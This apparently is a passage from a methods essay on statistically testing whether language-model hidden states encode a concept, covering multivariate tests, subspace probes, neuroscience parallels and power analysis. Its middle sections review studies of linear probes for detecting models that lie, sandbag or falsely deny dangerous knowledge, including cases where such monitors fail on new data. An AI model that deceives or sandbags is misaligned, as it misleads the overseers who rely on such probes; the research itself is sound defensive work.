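and the best AUC falls from 0.988 to 0.75. The shared disturbance moves the hidden state along exactly the direction in which the topic moves it, so no choice of weights can separate the two. Adding more coordinates of the same kind would never bring the separation above 1. An auditor who added up the separate SNRs would greatly overestimate how readable the topic is.

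### Choosing a test

The simplest test uses the largest coordinate statistic to check whether any single coordinate differs clearly between the classes, and corrects for the number of coordinates tried.

Hotelling's T², which the statistician Harold Hotelling introduced in 1931, extends the t-test to many dimensions. With n texts per class and a covariance matrix S estimated from them,

T² = (n/2) Δ̂ᵀS⁻¹Δ̂.

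Hotelling's T² equals the largest squared t-statistic that any direction gives on the data, and the test's significance threshold accounts for the search over all directions. Because T² uses the full covariance, it can detect the topic in the example where h₂ cancels the noise in h₁.

T² requires S⁻¹, and with 4,096 coordinates S has no inverse unless there are at least 4,098 texts in total. An auditor with 500 texts per class therefore can't compute T². Near that minimum, the test is very weak. In the spread-out example with independent noise, 2,049 texts per class would give it only a 9% chance of detecting the topic at the 5% level. Another 50 per class would make detection almost certain, because the estimate of S improves quickly as the number of texts rises above the minimum.

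If the auditor already knew Σ, the test could use it instead of S and would work with far fewer texts. The table compares this version with the largest coordinate statistic at 50 texts per class. All coordinates are independent with a known variance of 1, and both tests have a 5% chance of a false alarm. In the right column, one coordinate differs by 1 between the classes and the other 4,095 are noise.

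| | 4,096 shifts of 0.05 | One shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible AUC | 0.988 | 0.760 |
| Chance that the largest coordinate statistic detects the topic | 8% | 75% |
| Chance that T² with known covariance detects the topic | 87% | 9% |
| AUC of a mean-difference probe on new texts | 0.71 | 0.52 |

When only one coordinate is shifted, by 1, the univariate measure does much better, although the total signal is only about a tenth as large. The shifted coordinate has an expected statistic of 5, which is large enough to stand out among 4,096 tests. T² and the mean-difference probe also include the noise from the other 4,095 coordinates, which obscures the signal. Univariate measures make sense when a concept is strong in a few coordinates and data are scarce. If they find nothing, that is reason to doubt that a strong signal of this kind exists, but little evidence against a weak signal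 in every coordinate.

Regularised classifiers are the practical alternative when there are too few texts to estimate Σ well. One version uses the direction

w = (S + λI)⁻¹Δ̂,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. The added term makes the inverse exist however few texts there are. A very large λ turns w towards the mean difference, which ignores correlations, while a very small one brings it close to S⁻¹Δ̂, which uses them fully but also fits accidents of the sample.

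Whether a probe detects a concept can depend on λ. In the example where h₂ cancels the noise in h₁, the AUC is 0.996 with λ = 1 but 0.56 with λ = 100, even when Σ and Δ are known exactly, because the larger value keeps the probe from giving h₂ enough negative weight. An auditor should therefore try several values and choose between them using texts that are in neither the training set nor the final test set. Logistic regression involves a similar choice of penalty. A penalty on the squares of the weights suits a concept spread over many coordinates, and a penalty on their absolute values, which sets most weights to zero, suits one concentrated in a few.

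If I didn't know how the concept was spread across dimensions, I would not base a null result on either the largest coordinate statistic or the mean-difference probe alone. An auditor can run both a univariate test and a regularised classifier with little extra work, as long as they correct for using two tests.

### Distributed patterns in the brain

Neuroscientists faced this choice well before researchers began probing language models. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers used it to find the regions that respond most strongly to one category, such as faces. This method is close to a univariate search, and it does not show whether weaker responses elsewhere also carry information.

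Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001), in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, tested this in six people who looked at faces, cats, five kinds of man-made objects and nonsense pictures. They split each person's scans into odd-numbered and even-numbered runs. For every pair of categories, they checked whether one category's pattern in the even runs correlated better with its own pattern in the odd runs than with the other category's. It did in 96% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

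They then removed every voxel that responded most strongly to either of the two categories, and accuracy fell only to 94%. Even using only the small region that responded most to faces, they could identify the category from the pattern 83% of the time, and accuracy was above chance for every category except shoes. Similarly, removing any 100 of the spread-out example's 4,096 coordinates lowers the separation only from 3.20 to 3.16.

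The experiment is good evidence that weak responses carry information, but it does not settle how the brain organises categories. In a paper subtitled *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, Cowell and Cottrell trained a computer model on six of the photograph categories from an earlier fMRI study. Pattern analyses of the model's activations gave results consistent with both Haxby and colleagues' findings and a later study that had seemed to contradict them.

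Recordings from individual neurons show that a preset direction can miss much of the available information. In *Intelligent Information Loss*, Meyers and colleagues (2015) studied the face patches of macaque monkeys, small brain areas where most neurons respond more to faces than to other objects. They found that all the information they could extract was present in patterns across neurons, with relatively little in the neurons' total activity. Total activity is a preset direction that gives every neuron the same weight. This direction is best when a concept raises every coordinate equally, as in the spread-out example. If each shift of 0.05 were equally likely to be positive or negative, the total would typically do no better than one coordinate, with an AUC of about 0.51.

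Recent work on neural populations also measures how much information correlations add or remove. Linear Fisher information, the neuroscience counterpart of s², uses the same formula, ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ, but Δ is the change in the neurons' mean responses for a unit change in the stimulus. In *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex* (2026), Liu, Pletenev and colleagues calculated it twice for each recording, first from the real responses and then after shuffling the trials so that each neuron kept its own signal and noise but lost its correlations with the others. The shuffled value is the sum of the neurons' separate information, and they define redundancy as the shuffled value minus the real one.

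By this measure, the 4,096 independent coordinates have no redundancy. Adding a disturbance along the topic's direction raises redundancy to 10.2 − 0.9 = 9.3. In the example where one coordinate cancels the other's noise, redundancy is 0.01 − 16.01 = −16, because the coordinates carry far more together than separately.

Liu and colleagues recorded from visual area V4 while two monkeys learned to tell line orientations apart. Each monkey learned two tasks, and the researchers analysed between 17 and 55 recorded units (single neurons or small groups of them) per session. Redundancy was close to zero at the start of training and rose for both monkeys on both tasks, until about half of the average neuron's information was redundant. Individual neurons gained information, much of it shared with other neurons, and the population's total information did not fall. A test of single neurons would therefore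 have become more sensitive as the monkeys learned, but adding up the results of such tests would have increasingly overstated the population's information.

The average correlation between neurons showed no consistent change, so it would have been a poor guide to redundancy. The rise also depended on performing the task, since the researchers found no consistent increase when the same monkeys viewed the images passively. A measurement of separation therefore may not hold for the same neurons under different conditions.

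### When the instrument averages the signal away

A method that combines all the measurements can still miss a concept if the measurements blur it. *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA* (Dubois, de Berker and Tsao, 2015) compared electrode recordings with fMRI scans of the macaque face patches. MVPA, or multivariate pattern analysis, means reading a concept from many voxels together. According to the science blogger Neuroskeptic's summary, *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?*, the monkeys saw five men's faces from five angles. The researchers recorded neurons in four monkeys and scanned five, with one monkey in both groups.

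Pattern analysis of the scans recovered the viewing angle from all the face patches, which the neurons there also represented. It could not recover whose face the monkey was seeing, although neurons in the patches nearest the front of the brain represented identity very strongly. In one of these patches, neurons represented both viewpoint and identity, but the analysis recovered only viewpoint. A researcher with only the scans might have concluded that the patch did not distinguish between people.

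*Studying Conscious and Unconscious Vision with fMRI* (Dubois, 2013) is an earlier account of the work, with four faces and two scanned monkeys. The faces could be identified almost perfectly from the activity of 159 neurons in the patch furthest forward, but a linear classifier applied to the scans of that patch did no better than chance. Dubois tested several explanations for this difference. Weak scanner signal was not enough to explain it, because viewpoint could be read from other patches where the signal was about as weak. A shortage of neurons responding to identity did not explain it either, because at least as many neurons responded to identity as to viewpoint.

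The main difference was how the neurons were arranged. In the patch where neurons carried both kinds of information, neurons within a millimetre of each other tended to prefer similar viewpoints but not similar identities. A cubic millimetre of cortex contains roughly 20,000 to 30,000 neurons, so a voxel of that size blends the preferences of all of them.

The comparison is imperfect because the neurons and most of the scans came from different animals, and because Dubois pooled neurons recorded in different sessions. Pooling removes any noise that the neurons would have shared if recorded together, so the near-perfect score may overstate how much information they carry at any one moment. Even so, the gap between near-perfect and chance is large, and the explanation based on clustering is plausible.

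Suppose we average the same 4,096 independent coordinates in 64 groups of 64, as if each group were a voxel. If all the shifts of 0.05 within a group have the same sign, averaging keeps the whole signal, and a probe of the 64 averages still has a separation of 3.2 and an AUC of 0.988. If the signs are random, most of the signal cancels within each group, so the separation falls to about 0.4 and the best possible AUC to about 0.61. The signal can also cancel when researchers average a model's hidden states over the tokens of a text, as Hai and Li do, if a concept raises a coordinate at some tokens and lowers it at others.

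## Probing several directions in real language models

A preset direction can miss a concept that the hidden state clearly carries, while a probe of all 4,096 coordinates has 4,096 weights to estimate. A subspace probe is a compromise in which the auditor picks k directions, replaces each hidden state with its k projections, and fits a classifier to those. With k = 20, the classifier has only 20 weights to learn, so a few hundred labelled texts may be enough if the concept can be recovered from the 20 projections.

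### Choosing directions and raising k

Principal components are the most common choice of directions. The first is the direction along which the hidden states vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to all the earlier ones. They can be computed without labels. Another option is to use differences between class means, which require labels and suit concepts with many values because each class contributes its own vector. An auditor can also collect directions from several datasets, such as one dataset for each known kind of deception. Class-mean differences and directions from separate datasets are usually not perpendicular, so the auditor first replaces them with perpendicular unit vectors v₁, …, vₖ that span the same subspace.

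The classifier receives the readings rᵢ = vᵢ·h. If it is linear and the concept is yes/no, its score is

a₁r₁ + … + aₖrₖ + b = (a₁v₁ + … + aₖvₖ)·h + b,

which is again a projection onto one direction. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) proves the general version: the predictions of a linear probe with K classes depend on at most K − 1 directions, because only the differences between the class scores matter. So for a yes/no concept, k is the number of directions that training can combine, and the probe still reads only one. A nonlinear probe can use several at once, and so can a linear probe for a concept with many values.

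The auditor uses training examples to choose the directions and fit the classifier, scores the classifier on held-out examples, and repeats this for larger k. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how models encode the language of a text, used subspaces of 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 dimensions. Its data are 250 mathematics problems in eleven languages, and all eleven versions of a problem stay on the same side of the split, so that no probe is tested on a problem it was trained on in another language. An auditor of medical texts should likewise keep two reports of the same story on the same side. The study also trained probes on shuffled labels to measure chance performance.

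A score that rises with k proves little about the chosen directions, because any k directions capture some of the information about the concept. The score should be compared with those from random subspaces of the same size. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) shows how to draw such a subspace by filling a table of 4,096 rows and k columns with random normal numbers, then making the columns perpendicular and of length 1. If all coordinates have independent noise of equal size, a random subspace keeps k/4,096 of the squared separation on average. The next table gives the resulting AUC for the spread-out example (s = 3.2) and for the two ends of the range that Hai and Li estimated in real models.

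| Random directions (k) | s = 3.2 | s = 8 | s = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For a concept with a separation of 40, ten principal components that reach 0.92 are no better than ten random directions. Noise in real models varies greatly across directions, so the auditor should measure the random baseline over several draws instead of relying on the formula. If random subspaces score above chance and the chosen one doesn't, the concept is present and the directions were chosen badly.

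A probe of a small subspace can even be more accurate than a probe of the whole hidden state. *Beyond Language* (2026) looked for reasoning concepts that models encode in the same way whatever the format of the problem, and took its directions from the mean state of each concept. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe of ten such directions was 71.9% accurate, 18 points higher than a probe of the full state. A measure of how well distances between states match the concepts rose from 0.265 with one direction to 0.366 with eight, but only to 0.374 with 17. Much of the gain in accuracy probably comes from having fewer weights to estimate, though it is only trustworthy if the directions were chosen without using the test examples.

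An auditor who probes only the leading principal components can miss a concept that lies outside them. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) trained probes to tell ten languages apart, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. In the middle layers of several model families, including every Qwen3 model tested, a probe of the components that hold 98% of the variance was only about 9% accurate. A probe of the components that hold the other 2% was at least 99% accurate. The OPT and XGLM families showed the reverse, with the language information in the leading components throughout.

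### Deception in four sizes of Gemma 3

Kumar raised k for deception in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The main dataset has 1,000 factual questions, each with an answer given under a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) asking for honesty and another given under a prompt asking for a deliberately false answer. Of these 2,000 examples, 60% served for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Two more datasets of the same size contain lies told in role play and answers that contradict the model's own beliefs, the latter from a benchmark called MASK. Kumar recorded the hidden state at the last token of each answer and fitted logistic regression to its first k principal components. These are the AUCs on the factual questions:

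| Components (k) | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.977 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 20 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.998 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| Full hidden state | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Kumar concludes that the signal is "fundamentally linear but multi-dimensional". But the probe in every row reads a single direction, so the low scores at k = 1 show only that one direction, fixed before training, works poorly. At k = 5, training can pick any direction in a five-dimensional space. The scores show that a good direction lies mostly within the first five or ten components. A small neural network scored between 0.998 and 1.000, so there was almost no further signal for a nonlinear probe to detect.

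Kumar's sweep used only principal components, so it doesn't show whether they perform better than random directions. The comparison could matter because, by the idealised formula, one random direction would reach 0.67 if the separation were 40, about what the first component reached in two of the four models.

In a second test, Kumar checked whether any principal component of the difference vectors (the deceptive state minus the honest one) was larger than expected by chance. None was, in any dataset, and Kumar infers that many weak features carry the signal without forming a coherent subspace. Kumar estimated the chance level by randomly flipping the signs of the difference vectors 1,000 times. If the flips applied to whole vectors, as is usual, this test could hardly have found anything. Principal components are computed from the average of ddᵀ over the difference vectors d, minus d̄d̄ᵀ,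 where d̄ is their mean. Flipping d to −d leaves ddᵀ unchanged, so the flips affect only the mean. If deception shifts every state the same way, subtracting the mean removes that shift from the real data but not from the flipped data, whose mean is near zero. The real components should then be no larger than the flipped ones. Kumar's ratios for the first component, between 0.80 and 1.00, fit this expectation, so I would put no weight on the second test.

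The high scores also need careful interpretation, because the labels record whether the model was instructed to deceive rather than whether it lied. In 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model's response still contained the correct answer. The 4B probe scored 0.998 on the examples where the model had lied successfully and 0.999 on those where it had not. Kumar acknowledges that the probe detects the deceptive prompt whether or not a lie follows. A null result on this dataset would likewise have concerned the instruction, and would have provided little evidence about lies that a model tells unprompted. Kumar had also planned a sandbagging dataset, but filtering left at most one usable example per model.

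### When a direction fails on other data

Kumar predicted that if one universal direction encoded deception, a probe trained on any of the three datasets would score at least 0.90 on the others, but no probe did.

| Trained on → tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions → role play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Factual questions → MASK | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
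| Role play → factual questions | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role play → MASK | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| MASK → factual questions | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
| MASK → role play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

On its own dataset, every one of these probes scored at least 0.98. The layer doesn't seem to be the cause, since retraining the probes at the layer that suited the target dataset brought no improvement on average in the two larger models. (The averages that Kumar gives for this check are higher than the table implies, 0.602 against 0.418 for the 27B model, so its exact size is doubtful.)

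The direction with an AUC of 0.147 separates the MASK labels, but in reverse, so flipping the probe's sign would raise the AUC to 0.853. The scores in the last row are all close to 0.5, as expected from a direction that does not separate the labels. An auditor who treats every AUC below 0.6 as "not detected" would report both results the same way.

Failed transfer also doesn't rule out another direction that works for all the datasets. Suppose one kind of deception shifts two coordinates by (1, −0.5), another shifts them by (−0.5, 1), and each coordinate has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A probe trained on the first kind points along (1, −0.5) and ranks the second kind almost entirely backwards, with an AUC near 0. Yet the direction (1, 1) has an AUC of 0.99 on both. Looking for such a direction requires training on both kinds together.

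Kumar ran a similar test with writing style. When the 27B model was asked to answer in eight different styles, including those of a pirate, a small child and a robot, the original probe did no better than chance on its hidden states, with an average AUC of 0.485. New probes trained on plain answers and four of the styles averaged 0.983 on the other four. Kumar attributes the improvement to the varied training data, but the second experiment also moved from layer 27 to layer 34, where a probe trained on plain answers alone already averaged 0.921. Most of the improvement therefore came with the change of layer. Either way, the chance-level result applies only to the original probe's direction at layer 27.

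*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, by Yoo and Skapars, distinguishes more clearly between a failed direction and missing information. A probe trained on 231 role-play answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 172 of them deceptive, scored 0.606 on sandbagging. A probe trained on sandbagging reached 0.869 using only 100 principal components of the role-play states. Those components were computed without the sandbagging data, so the role-play probe's direction missed information that was present in the hidden states.

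Yoo and Skapars also asked whether the role-play data could have produced a better direction. They added components one at a time, keeping whichever most improved the score on labelled sandbagging examples, but fitted the weights only to the role-play data. The resulting directions used 14 components on average and scored 0.832 on held-out sandbagging examples. Yoo and Skapars call this score an upper bound because they used sandbagging labels to choose the components. Taking the same number of components in order of variance did far worse. In a search over the whole sandbagging set, the selected components included the 9th, 19th and 62nd by variance but none of the first eight.

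In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in Gemma 2 9B. A deception probe trained with a standard pair of honest and dishonest instructions had an AUC of 0.374 on one part of MASK, while probes trained on the test datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. They also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, training facts, layers and token positions. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in scores, and the layer for only 2.7%. An instruction about lying under pressure raised the AUC on that part of MASK to 0.697, though they picked the best instruction after seeing the scores. A null result from a probe trained on other data therefore depends heavily on the wording of its training instructions.

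More flexible probes do not seem to fix the problem. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained several kinds of probe on general examples of lying and tested them on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B when it falsely denied having dangerous knowledge. Two-thirds of the way through the network, the AUC was 0.13 for logistic regression, 0.15 for a probe restricted to two directions and 0.12 for a quadratic probe. A new probe trained on the same dataset reached 0.95. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the new probe read the hidden state after a follow-up question ("Was your last response deceptive?"), where the signal may be stronger. Still, the old probes' scores are again reversed, falling well below the chance level of 0.5, so even these probes had picked up something related to the lie.

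A truth probe can end up backwards if it is trained only on cases where the model was told to answer truthfully. In those cases, the true answer is always the answer that the instructions call for, so the probe could learn to track either one. If it learns the second, it will read the opposite of the truth when the model is told to lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) therefore recommends training on both kinds of instruction where labelled deceptive examples exist. It also recommends reporting one frozen direction beside the refitted probes before concluding that the representation has changed. An auditor should do the same with a null result, because a low frozen score with a high refitted one means that the direction is out of date and the concept is still there.

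### A direction that matched the full hidden state

In Nabi's comparison of reasoning tasks with factual questions, unlike in Kumar's curve, the mean-difference direction did as well as a probe on all 1,024 dimensions. The 400 examples came from two sets of mathematics problems and two of trivia questions, with prompt lengths matched between the groups. The best mean-difference direction and the full probe each classified 99.75% of held-out examples correctly and had an AUC of 1.000, while a probe trained on random labels scored 0.48.

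An auditor could therefore have detected this distinction without estimating any correlations between coordinates. It is less clear what else the result shows, because quite different directions can all score perfectly. Around layer 15, the mean-difference direction and the fitted one had a cosine of only about 0.75, an angle of roughly 41 degrees, yet both scored at or near 1. If the separation is 8, a direction that keeps three-quarters of it still has a separation of 6 and an AUC of 0.99999. A wide range of directions worked, so there was no single "reasoning direction" to find.

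It is also uncertain whether the direction has to do with reasoning. A classifier that saw only which words each prompt contained had an AUC of 0.991, as expected when one group consists of mathematics problems. Matching the prompts' lengths helped, reducing the AUC of a classifier based on length alone to 0.66. But the words still distinguish the groups so well that the hidden states may mainly reflect the subject of the prompt. Nabi acknowledges this and limits the claim to these two groups of tasks. The result shows that some distinctions can be read from a simple preset direction. It gives no reason to expect the same of subtler distinctions, where the separation might be 1 instead of 8 and each degree of misalignment would reduce accuracy.

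### Days of the week and digits

Deception and the contrast between reasoning and recall are yes/no concepts, so a linear probe for them reads only one direction. Some concepts inherently need more than one. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that cannot be split into independent one-dimensional ones. They found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles. They also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for modular addition, such as working out that four days after Saturday is Wednesday.

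Put the seven days at equal steps around a circle with radius 1, and suppose that this is all the hidden state holds about the day. A direction that points at Monday gives these readings:

| Day | Reading |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

One direction sorts the seven days into only four groups, because some days, such as Tuesday and Sunday, get the same reading. Turning the direction slightly would give every day a different reading, but some readings would be so close that a little noise would mix them up. Two directions recover the day completely.

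Whether one direction is enough depends on the question. A threshold of 0.8 on the readings above identifies Monday perfectly. But no direction in the plane separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days with an AUC above 0.67, because the three days are not neighbours on the circle. Giving a linear probe both directions does not help, since it still combines them into one. A nonlinear probe of the same two readings would classify every day correctly. In a real model, the hidden state usually holds more about each day than its place on a circle, and a linear probe could also use that extra information.

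The circle is under dispute. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) argues that the days are arranged as spokes instead. It tests Llama-3.1-8B with 6,720 prompts that express different degrees of uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." Such prompts are a sensible test because the point halfway between Monday and Wednesday on a ring represents Tuesday, but being unsure between Monday and Wednesday does not mean Tuesday. Spokes pointing outwards in different directions would still need at least two dimensions.

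In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) measured how many directions it takes to represent arithmetic concepts. (This is not the Kumar of the deception study.) They gave GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B addition and multiplication problems using two numbers from 0 to 99, such as 23 × 17, and recorded the hidden state at the equals sign for the problems each model answered correctly. They tested 108 concepts, including the digits of the two numbers, the carries and the digits of the answer.

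They used a permutation test to choose k, the number of directions, rather than raising it by hand. For each concept, they averaged the hidden states for each value, such as each of the ten possible digits, and found the main directions along which the averages differ. They then shuffled the values at random 1,000 times and kept each direction that was stronger than the 99th percentile of the corresponding directions in the shuffled data. At least one direction passed in 89% of the 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and concept. The median number kept was nine, the mean was 18.3 and the maximum was 199.

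The median of nine partly reflects the number of values a digit can take, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that these concepts are spread out. Ten averages, measured from their common mean, can differ along at most nine directions, so nine is the maximum for any digit. A yes/no concept, such as whether the units carry in an addition, can have at most one by this method. The median does show that an auditor with one preset direction would see only a small part of what the model represents about a digit, but not that the model uses each of the nine directions.

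Many of the directions also belong to more than one concept. In 23 × 17, the last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for that digit may be detecting the product 21. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues estimated that 80% of pairs of concepts in addition, and 90% in multiplication, had subspaces closer together than expected by chance. They then fitted shapes such as helices and tori to the states within each subspace, before and after removing the directions of related concepts. By their criterion, 81% of 1,330 shapes came from a related concept.

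They also tested which parts of the hidden state the models use. Replacing the part inside a probe's subspace with its average lowered accuracy by a mean of 12.6 percentage points. Doing the same to only the directions that the fitted shape occupied, of which there were at most five, lowered it by 7.7 points, about 61% of the whole subspace's effect. The whole subspace's effect ranged from 5.0 points in Llama to 18.1 in Pythia.

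## Checking that the test could have found the concept

An auditor may choose the directions well, fit the probe on suitable data and still get an AUC close to 0.5. The more often the same test would miss a concept that is present, the weaker this result is as evidence that the concept is absent from the hidden states.

### Significance and power

The null hypothesis of the significance test is that the probe's scores are unrelated to the labels. At the 5% level, a result counts as a detection only if results at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if the null hypothesis were true. The test's power is the probability of a detection when an effect of a stated size exists.

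Both are easy to calculate for AUC. Suppose a fixed probe scores n₊ positive and n₋ negative held-out examples, with no ties. If the null hypothesis is true, the measured AUC averages 0.5 and has a standard deviation of exactly

σ₀ = √((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋)).

If the probe performs at chance, the standard error of its AUC is close to 1/√(3n) for n examples split equally between the classes. With 1,000 examples the standard error is 0.018, so a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects chance performance only if the AUC is above 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.018 = 0.530.

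In the spread-out example, a single coordinate has a true AUC of 0.514. With 1,000 held-out texts, the test would detect this only 19% of the time. To reach 80%, a common target for power, the auditor would need about 10,400 texts. The general formula is

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / (3(AUC − 0.5)²),

where z₁ is 1.645 for the 5% level and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. An auditor who wants to rule out AUCs above 0.55, as in the sample claim given earlier, needs about 820 held-out texts.

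*Replication of null results* points out that even a test with 80% power misses the effect 20% of the time. Suppose the auditor thought beforehand that the concept was equally likely to be absent or present at the stated size. A null result has a 95% chance if the concept is absent and a 20% chance if it is present, so it raises the probability of absence from 50% to 83%. With 19% power, a null result would raise it only to 54%.

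Researchers often ignore whether their test could have found an effect. According to *Why and how we should join the shift from significance testing*, around half of published papers across several fields wrongly conclude "no effect" from a non-significant result. In probing, *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) used simulations to estimate the statistical power of comparisons between two probing setups. Hai and Li's study of bias probes deals directly with null results.

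### When few texts carry the evidence

Hai and Li imagine an auditor who tests the same model for gender information on three different sets of texts. On the doctor sentences quoted earlier, the probe's AUC is 1.0. On a corpus where about seven in ten sentences mention no demographic attribute, it is 0.70. On a hundred sentences with even fewer markers, it is 0.55, which is less than one standard deviation above chance.

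Let α be the share of texts that carry a marker, and let s be the separation between the two marked groups. Hai and Li assume that unmarked texts have random labels and lie, on average, halfway between the groups. Now draw one positive and one negative text. With probability α² both carry a marker, and the best direction ranks them correctly with probability Φ(s/√2), as before. With probability 2α(1 − α) only one does, which halves the distance between the means. With probability (1 − α)² neither does, and the ranking is a coin toss. Adding these up gives

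AUC(α) = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2.

The AUC cannot exceed 1 − (1 − α)²/2, however large s is, because no probe can rank two unmarked texts better than chance. At α = 0.3, this limit is 0.755. Hai and Li prove that, under their assumptions, nonlinear probes cannot achieve a higher AUC than the formula gives either.

They tested it on four sizes of GPT-2, on BERT-base and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for four dimensions of bias (gender, race, religion and age). For each dimension, they wrote 340 pairs of sentences that differ only in the marker, such as "man" or "woman", and 680 randomly labelled neutral sentences with "person" or "individual". They averaged each sentence's middle-layer hidden states over its tokens and fitted a logistic regression to the averages.

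When every sentence carried a marker, the AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and dimension. With markers in 30% of 300 sentences, the AUCs fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, below the predicted 0.755, because 300 sentences are too few to find the best direction. Hai and Li estimated s once for each combination, from the fully marked sentences, and used it to predict the AUC at nine values of α. The predictions were off by an average of 0.015 for the median combination and 0.048 for the worst. These small errors are better evidence for the predicted effect of α than for the estimates of s, because the predicted curve hardly depends on s above s = 6.6.

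Misleading null results were also common in the experiment. Of the 216 tests (24 combinations at nine values of α), 162 detected the attribute. The other 54 missed an attribute that the model encodes, since the perfect scores on fully marked sentences had already shown that every model encodes every attribute. More flexible probes did worse in a separate comparison of 72 settings with 300 sentences each. The linear probe detected the attribute in 69 settings, a small neural network in 53 and a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel in 46.

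### The smallest detectable share

To find the smallest share of marked texts that a test can reliably detect, α\*, set the gain over chance equal to what the test needs:

AUC(α\*) − 0.5 = (z₁ + z₂)σ₀.

When s and α are small, the gain is roughly αs/(2√π), which gives Hai and Li's approximation

α\* ≈ 2.05(z₁ + z₂)/(s√n).

With s = 1, n = 1,000, a 5% level and 80% power, the approximation gives α = 2.05 × 2.487/31.6 = 0.16. The exact condition requires a gain of 2.487 × 0.0183 = 0.045, which is reached at α = 0.17. So about one text in six must carry evidence of the concept, even if the auditor already knows the best direction.

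The approximation fails when s is large because it treats the gain as proportional to s. Once the probe ranks nearly all marked texts correctly, more separation adds little.

| Separation (s) | Held-out texts (n) | α\*, approximation | α\*, exact condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.161 | 0.166 |
| 8 | 100 | 0.064 | 0.157 |
| 40 | 100 | 0.013 | 0.157 |

At s = 8, a test on 100 texts, 6.4% of them marked, would have about 28% power, although the approximation gives 80%. Reaching 80% would take about 550 texts.

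Hai and Li are inconsistent about when the approximation holds. They derive it for weak signals, but their abstract omits that condition, even though every separation they measured on their template sentences was above 8. They correctly note in their proof and their results for real models that the threshold stops depending on s above about 6, but elsewhere they claim that it is proportional to 1/s "exactly". The error need not affect an audit, because their step-by-step procedure uses the exact condition.

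The auditor must still choose s and α, and both are easy to get wrong. When Hai and Li replaced their templates with paraphrases written by a language model, the separations fell by roughly half or more. For gender in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, s dropped from 8.3 to 2.8. A separation measured on templated sentence pairs is therefore a poor guide to natural text, so it is safer to plan for the smallest separation that would matter. Counting markers can also understate α. A probe trained only on gender markers ranked "neutral" sentences about occupations by their gender stereotype, with AUCs between 0.69 and 0.87.

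### False alarms from many dimensions

A test must also be unlikely to find a concept that isn't there. When there are more dimensions than examples, some direction separates almost any labels perfectly on the training data. Hai and Li's naive estimate of s was 3.24 with 768 dimensions, 300 examples and a true separation of 0, which would correspond to an AUC of 0.99. The cross-fitting described earlier reduced it to 0.50.

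That is much better, but a separation of 0.50 still corresponds to an AUC of 0.64. Since s cannot be negative, estimation errors probably push the result upwards when the true value is 0. An auditor should compare even a cross-fitted estimate with the values the same method gives when there is no signal.

A permutation test makes this comparison for any measure. The auditor shuffles the labels to break their connection to the hidden states, trains and scores a new probe, and repeats this B times. If b of the shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.005.

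After each shuffle of the labels, the auditor has to repeat every choice that used them. Suppose an auditor tests 32 layers on 100 texts and reports the best one. If the layers' scores were independent, the best AUC would average about 0.62 even with no signal. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the real average would be lower. If the auditor shuffles the labels only after choosing the layer, the test will not account for the increase in AUC that comes from picking the best layer.

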